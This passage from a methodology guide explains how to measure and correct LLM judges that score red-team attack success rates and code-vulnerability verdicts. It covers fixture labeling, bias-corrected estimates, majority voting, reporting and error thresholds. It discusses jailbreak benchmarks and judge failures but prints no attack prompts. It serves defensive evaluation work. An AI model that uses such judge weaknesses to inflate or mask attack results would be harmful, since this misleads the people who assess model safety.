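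A team has to estimate recall and specificity from a limited number of labeled fixtures, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. The table applies that formula to the example, with 1,000 attacks.

| Labeled fixtures | 95% interval for the true success rate |
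|---|---|
| 10 successes and 10 failures | 0% to 44% |
| 100 of each | 16% to 32% |
| 500 of each | 20% to 30% |

With 20 fixtures, the correction is almost useless. Adding attacks wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the fixtures. Splitting the fixtures unevenly between failed and successful attacks can help. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten of each, followed by more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty. Here the judge evaluates about three failed attacks for every successful one, so specificity matters more than recall, and the best split of fixtures is also nearly three to one.

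#### What the correction assumes

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the judge has to be better than chance, which means that its recall and specificity must add up to more than 100%. No formula can correct the results of a judge that does no better than chance. If the sum is only slightly above 100%, the denominator is tiny and the corrected rate becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes. With a recall of 60% and a specificity of 50%, for example, a change of one point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

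Recall and specificity must also be the same in the evaluation as on the fixtures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measures GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of comments from scientific reviews and uses them to correct a result for 65,704 pairs.

In security work, the assumption often fails. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on two target models, each of which gives in to half of the attacks. The judge reports 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because it makes different kinds of error on each. These figures imply a recall of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first model, and 90% and 70% on the second. If a team measured the error rates on the first model and used them to correct the second model's result, it would get

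$$\frac{0.60 + 0.84 - 1}{0.76 + 0.84 - 1} = \frac{0.44}{0.60} \approx 73\%$$

The true rate is 50%, so the correction more than doubled the error. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and each attack method. They cite a case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for harmful compliance, an error that was rare with other models.

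An alternative is to have people label some of the new target's own replies. Suppose the judge flags 30% of 1,000 replies, and people label a random 100 of them. The judge flags 31 of those 100, but people find only 24 successes. The judge's rate is seven points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 23%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. It doesn't assume that error rates carry over from one target to another, but it requires new human labels for every target.

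The correction must also match how the evaluation counts success. If an attack gets ten tries and counts as successful when the judge flags any one reply, a specificity of 88% per reply falls to about 28% per request (0.88¹⁰), assuming errors are independent. The team would have to measure the judge's errors on whole sets of ten tries.

Finally, the formula treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that the labelers either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements.

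### When the human labelers disagree

Errors in the labels usually make a judge look worse than it is. If 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of the judge's mistakes, a perfect judge will appear 95% accurate and a judge that is 90% accurate will appear 86% accurate. But if the people labeling the data and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, such as believing a confident but false claim that some code is safe, the judge will look better than it is.

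Labelers and judges often disagree because they define success differently, rather than because of carelessness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge that counts only usable instructions would label some of those replies harmless and would seem to make many mistakes against those labels. The labelers and the judge therefore need the same written definition.

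The requests can be unclear as well. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had listed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that complying would clearly break the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high attack success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe, however good the judge is.

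At least two people should label each fixture without seeing the judge's verdict, and a report should state how often they agreed. Without that figure, readers can't easily tell whether the judge disagrees with people more than people disagree with one another. The check of GPT-5.2 by Erez and colleagues has this weakness because the paper's first author was the only labeler.

Some cases will remain unsettled. Yang and colleagues give these a third label, "disputed", instead of forcing them into "safe" or "unsafe". A team can then report accuracy on the settled fixtures, along with the range of possible accuracy on the full set. If a judge is right on 81 of 90 settled fixtures and another ten are disputed, its accuracy is 90% on the settled ones and between 81% and 91% on all 100.

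## What should be done with a judge that disagrees with itself?

A team should find out why the verdicts change before it tries to make them agree. It can rewrite an unclear rubric, supply missing code, or take a majority vote over several calls to reduce random variation. But voting won't correct a mistake that the judge makes in most of its calls, and deleting the difficult fixtures hides the inconsistency without fixing it.

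### Finding the cause of a flip

After ruling out a parser error, the best first step is to compare the judge's written reasons from all the runs on one fixture and look for where they diverge.

| Likely cause | What the reasons look like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The fixture is ambiguous | Each reason is sensible, and human labelers also split | Keep the fixture, mark it as disputed and report it separately |
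| The rubric is unclear | The reasons agree on the facts but apply different rules | Add a rule for this kind of case |
| Evidence is missing | The reasons make different guesses about something outside the input | Add the missing material, or allow the answer "uncertain" |
| The model is erratic | Some reasons misread the input or contradict their own verdict | Lower the temperature, use a stronger model or take a vote |

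Suppose a fixture contains code that passes a visitor's input through a function called `clean()` and then into a database query. If the fixture omits the source of `clean()`, the judge may treat the cleaned input as safe in one run and unsafe in another. Adding the function's source can settle this in a way that switching to a better model can't.

Ambiguous fixtures are harder to handle because they may have no single correct answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that the criteria for many items allow more than one valid interpretation, so a person or a model may find several ratings reasonable. A verdict that flips on such an item may accurately reflect the item's ambiguity.

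Biskupski and Kleber read the explanations of three judges. Up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ 32B were of high quality, and the few poor ones came from reading the task differently from the human annotator, which suggests an unclear rubric. For the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, only 80% to 86% were of high quality, and the explanations often didn't fit the verdicts. In one case, the target model had refused to help with stealing artwork. In its explanation, the judge praised the reply for avoiding illegal content, then criticized it for giving some information on how to identify valuable pieces, which the reply had not done. The verdict of "not_illegal" was right, but when an explanation supports both verdicts, the judge could easily give the opposite one on the next run.

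A written reason is only a clue, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for either verdict. An evaluator can test a diagnosis by changing one thing and running the fixture again, perhaps 20 times. If adding the source of `clean()` turns a mixture of verdicts into 20 identical ones, the missing code was probably the cause.

The team then needs different fixtures to measure the improved judge, because a rubric rewritten to settle three particular fixtures will do well on those three. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK and the US, advises evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of items and report results on another. It calls not doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

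### Why difficult fixtures should stay

Deleting the unstable fixtures is the quickest way to raise an agreement score. In the example of 20 fixtures and five runs, removing the three with mixed verdicts would raise the share of unanimous fixtures from 85% to 100% and kappa from 0.82 to 1. Precision over the five runs would rise from 83% to 89%. But the judge would be the same, and it would still change its verdicts on similar code in real use.

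A set of easy cases is worth building if the name makes clear that they are easy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes with two collections. ReliableBench contains harmful requests whose replies are easier to judge consistently, so it suits comparisons of attacks, where judge errors get in the way. JudgeStressTest contains cases that judges got wrong and is better for testing the judge itself. A team that removes a fixture because its label is wrong or its content is damaged should record the removal and the reason.

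### What a majority vote can repair

Majority voting means making several independent calls on the same input and taking the more common verdict. If a single call is right with probability $p$ on a fixture, the chance that at least three of five calls are right is

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

For a fixture that the judge gets right 80% of the time, this is 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205, or 94%.

| Chance that one call is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
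|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Voting makes the judge's usual verdict on a fixture more likely to win, which helps if that verdict is right and does harm if it is wrong. If the judge is wrong in every call, taking five votes doesn't change the result.

The percentages apply to one fixture at a time, so a judge with an average accuracy of 80% will not necessarily reach 94%. If it is always right on 80 of 100 fixtures and always wrong on the other 20, voting leaves its accuracy at 80%. The judge in the 20-fixture example is close to this extreme. If its observed shares are the true probabilities, a vote of five would raise its expected accuracy only from 84% to 85%, at five times the price. No number of votes could raise it above 90%, because the judge always gets two of the fixtures wrong.

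Experiments with real models fit this arithmetic. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority of three runs was more accurate than the average single run, and for two of their three models it beat even the best single run. Switching off random sampling would also have made the ratings repeatable, but it lowered accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that voting helped in both fields it tested, especially coding, though with diminishing returns. The gain came mainly from reducing "unstable sampling noise". But *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurt small models on most hard science problems. None of these results comes from a security judge, but they suggest that a team should first measure whether voting helps on its own labeled fixtures.

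A majority vote can also flip when it is repeated. On a fixture with a 60% chance of a "vulnerable" verdict, two single calls disagree 48% of the time, and two majority votes of five calls each still disagree 43% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* calls the share of cases where two batches of calls produce different winners the "champion flip rate". A team that uses voting should measure this rate by repeating the whole vote, because agreement between single calls doesn't measure how consistent the voted verdict is. Close cases may need many more votes than Yagubyan's average of 11.

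Asking the judge to check its own work lowered nearly all of the scores in Biskupski and Kleber's study. They gave six models a second prompt with the original task and the first answer, and asked them to correct any errors. F1 fell by about one point for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and by more for the two weakest models. The second call isn't an independent vote, because its prompt includes the first answer.

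### Flagging a case if any call flags it

A team that fears missed vulnerabilities may prefer to flag a case if any of the five calls returns "vulnerable". The chance of a flag is then $1 - (1-p)^5$. This is the same formula as for an attack with five tries, but $p$ is now the chance that a single call returns "vulnerable", correctly or not. The table compares this rule with stricter ones.

| Chance of "vulnerable" in one call | Any of 5 | At least 2 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
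|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 91% | 68% | 8% |
| 40% | 92% | 66% | 32% | 1% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rule catches 99% of vulnerable fixtures that one call would flag 60% of the time. But it also flags 92% of safe fixtures that one call would flag 40% of the time, so it hardly separates the two groups. It also increases false alarms on ordinary safe code. If each call has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 safe files would produce about 49 false alarms, compared with 10 from a single call per file.

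For the 20-fixture example, the expected results are:

| Rule | Vulnerable fixtures flagged (of 10) | Safe fixtures flagged (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| Any of 5 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| All 5 | 8.1 | 1.0 |

Compared with a majority vote, the "any" rule catches about 0.3 more vulnerabilities and raises 1.2 more false alarms. It is worth using on this set if a missed vulnerability is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. But half of these fixtures are vulnerable. If only one file in 100 were, a missed vulnerability would have to be more than about 390 times as bad. No rule in the table catches the vulnerable fixture that the judge never flags.

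The International Network's guide notes that the choice of rule also changes what the result means. An attack success rate based on majority votes applies to a judge that takes several votes per case. If the product calls its judge only once per case, the report should give the single-call figures.

### Ties, skipped votes and human review

An odd number of calls prevents ties only if every call returns a verdict. If one of five calls is skipped, the vote can end two to two. Counting the skipped call as "safe" would settle the tie with a verdict the judge never gave. It is better to accept a verdict only when three of the five planned calls agree, because the skipped calls could not then have changed the outcome. Two "vulnerable" verdicts, one "safe" and two skips should count as undecided, because the full vote could have gone either way.

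*How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from Arize, which sells evaluation software, recommends keeping ties and low-consensus cases instead of labeling them arbitrarily. The advice is about human labelers' votes, but it suits a judge's votes too.

A team that needs only the majority verdict can save money by making the calls one at a time and stopping when three agree. This always gives the same majority verdict as making all five calls. In the example, it would take about 63 calls instead of 100, because most fixtures need only three. But the team shouldn't calculate self-agreement from these calls, because the stopping rule affects which verdicts it sees.

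A split vote may be most useful for identifying cases a person should check. If the 20 fixtures are typical, about 14% of cases would get mixed verdicts over five calls. For 300 alerts, that is 41 cases, which would take 7 to 14 hours to review at the pace of Tencent's developers, compared with 50 to 100 hours for all 300. At 12 cents a call, judging each alert five times would cost $180 instead of $36 for a single pass, a small increase compared with the cost of the developers' time.

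If the reviewers were always right, expected accuracy would rise from 84% to about 90%. Nearly all the remaining errors would come from the two kinds of fixture that the judge always gets wrong, because a unanimous vote never reaches a reviewer. People should therefore check a random sample of unanimous verdicts too. If 10% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one error. Reviewers should decide before they see the judge's votes.

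### Choosing a different judge: a study of 37 models

Sometimes the right remedy is a different model or prompt. Biskupski and Kleber's study shows how to narrow down many candidates in stages. They wrote five types of prompt: two basic ones that asked for the verdict either first or last, one with detailed criteria, one that added worked examples, and one that had the judge first write its own answer to the user's request. They tested judges on 534 labeled entries in eight sets, covering subjects such as malicious code, personal information and jailbreaks.

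| Stage | Test | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Usable output | 15 harmless entries, with valid JSON in at least 90% of outputs | 30 of 37 models |
| Correctness, small test | About 30 entries per set, with a minimum F1 of 0.85 for small models and 0.9 for others | 12 models and 3 prompts |
| Correctness, full test | All 534 entries | Best F1: 0.96, for GPT-4o with worked examples |
| Stability | Five runs over all entries at temperature 0 | Lowest agreement: 95.54% |

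Besides models that scored poorly, the researchers dropped OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked so many inputs, and others because they were slow without being more accurate. They kept Gemini 1.5 Pro, although it often produced broken JSON, and made their parser more tolerant. The best prompt depended on the model. Worked examples helped most large models but not most small ones.

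The stability results are another reason not to choose a judge by its consistency. Gemma 2 9B repeated its verdicts more often than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was the most accurate with every prompt. The researchers guess that small models' output varies less, but they didn't test this.

Their 95.54% is a good result for unchanged inputs at temperature 0, but it doesn't measure consistency on reworded ones. It also doesn't justify their conclusion that a chance-corrected score is unnecessary, because they had deliberately balanced the positive and negative labels, and kappa and raw agreement are least likely to lead to different conclusions when labels are balanced.

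Only 34 of the 534 entries were jailbreaks, and one person labeled everything. On the jailbreaks, the prompt with worked examples often led models of up to 32 billion parameters to break the output format, leaving only 74% to 85% of their outputs usable. At 74%, about nine of the 34 verdicts would be missing. The average F1 weighted each set by its number of usable outputs, so jailbreaks would count for less in the score of a judge that often broke the format on them. The small correctness test also used entries from the full sets, which may slightly favor the models it selected. A security team could copy the stages but would need far more attacks, and it should report coverage on them separately. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a judge now.

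*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes checking first whether a judge is consistent, and comparing it with human ratings only if it is. Biskupski and Kleber's order, with accuracy first, needs fewer runs because one is enough to eliminate an inaccurate judge, though a judge near the cut-off may pass or fail by luck. Once only a few candidates are left, the order hardly matters, since five runs on labeled fixtures measure both accuracy and consistency.

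### A complete report for one judge

A reader should be able to repeat the test from the report and see where the judge fails. The International Network's guide recommends keeping the judge's full logs along with the model version, provider, settings, prompt templates and exact version of the code. PyRIT automates part of this by giving each scoring configuration an identifier, as Song describes. This is a report for the judge in the 20-fixture example, with invented settings:

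| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a piece of code is vulnerable, before a developer reviews it |
| Configuration | Dated model version and provider; prompt version 3; rubric version 2; temperature 0 requested and accepted; parser version 5 |
| Fixtures | 20, of which 10 vulnerable and 10 safe; 4 borderline; two labelers, who first agreed on 18 |
| Runs | Five, on five different days, with response caching off; one call per verdict |
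| Coverage | 100 of 100 calls |
| Skipped calls | None (timeouts 0, refusals 0, unreadable outputs 0); no retries |
| Self-agreement | Unanimous on 17 of 20; pairwise agreement 0.91; Fleiss' kappa 0.82; agreement on positives 0.91 |
| Precision | Mean 83%, range 73% to 90%, standard deviation 7 points |
| Recall | Mean 86%, range 80% to 90%, standard deviation 5 points |
| Flipped fixtures | One vulnerable (flagged in runs 1, 2 and 3); two safe (flagged in runs 1 and 4, and in runs 2 and 4) |
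| Stable errors | One vulnerable fixture never flagged; one safe fixture always flagged |
| Diagnosis | Missing source code on the vulnerable fixture; unclear rubric on both safe ones |

If any calls to the judge had failed, the report would also give the lowest and highest precision and recall possible given the missing verdicts. The verdicts from each run belong in an attached file.

### How good is good enough?

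The International Network's official guide, published in July 2026, advises evaluators to compare a judge with human judgments on a representative sample, take particular care with non-deterministic judges, and consider whether a fixed rule would work instead. It sets no minimum agreement score and doesn't cover red-team testing, so a security team has to adapt the advice.

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on similar guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March 2026. A second draft, announced in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), notes that requirements and methods can vary significantly between fields. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a statistical tool instead. *Skewed Score*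 (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian model to assess automated graders, and AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the same analysis can answer the evaluation's main question.

A team can work out its own threshold from the cost of errors. Suppose a "safe" verdict closes an alert with no human review. Let $m$ be the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong, $L$ the cost of a missed vulnerability and $R$ the cost of a review. If a reviewer would catch the vulnerability, closing the alert automatically is cheaper when

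$$m < \frac{R}{L}$$

If a review costs $15 and a missed vulnerability costs $15,000, no more than one "safe" verdict in 1,000 may be wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would need about 3,000 "safe" verdicts on different pieces of realistic code, all of them correct. If later checks would limit the damage to $300, the threshold would be 5% and 59 correct verdicts would be enough, though that is still more than a test with 20 fixtures can provide.

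Because self-agreement limits accuracy, a required accuracy implies a minimum self-agreement. A team that needs 99% accuracy needs a pairwise agreement of at least 0.98. The example judge's agreement is 0.91, so the team can reject it without measuring its accuracy.

The example judge might still be useful for deciding which alerts developers read first, because a wrong verdict would then cause a delay rather than a missed vulnerability. The team should set the threshold before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that its judge meets.

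### When to test again

Any change to the configuration, even an apparent improvement, calls for a new test. *When “Better” Prompts Hurt* (2026) replaced task-specific prompts for Llama 3 8B with a generic "improved" one. The model followed instructions better, but its pass rate fell from 100% to 90% on information extraction and from 93.3% to 80% on keeping to the rules for answering from supplied documents. The test sets were small and the model wasn't a judge, but a rewritten judge prompt could likewise improve verdicts on one kind of case and worsen them on another. Attest's *Judge Calibration*, the documentation of a testing tool, treats all earlier comparisons with human labels as invalid once the rubric version changes.

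A judge needs a new test, with new labeled fixtures, when it has to grade a new target model, kind of attack or subject, even if the judge itself hasn't changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied with all three.

Silent updates by the provider are harder to notice. Running the stable fixtures once a week and comparing the verdicts with earlier ones can help reveal them. If each of the 17 stable fixtures in the example had a 1% chance of a different verdict in any run, two or more would change in the same week only about 1% of the time. Two changes would therefore be a good reason to repeat the full test and recheck any results the judge has produced since the last normal week.
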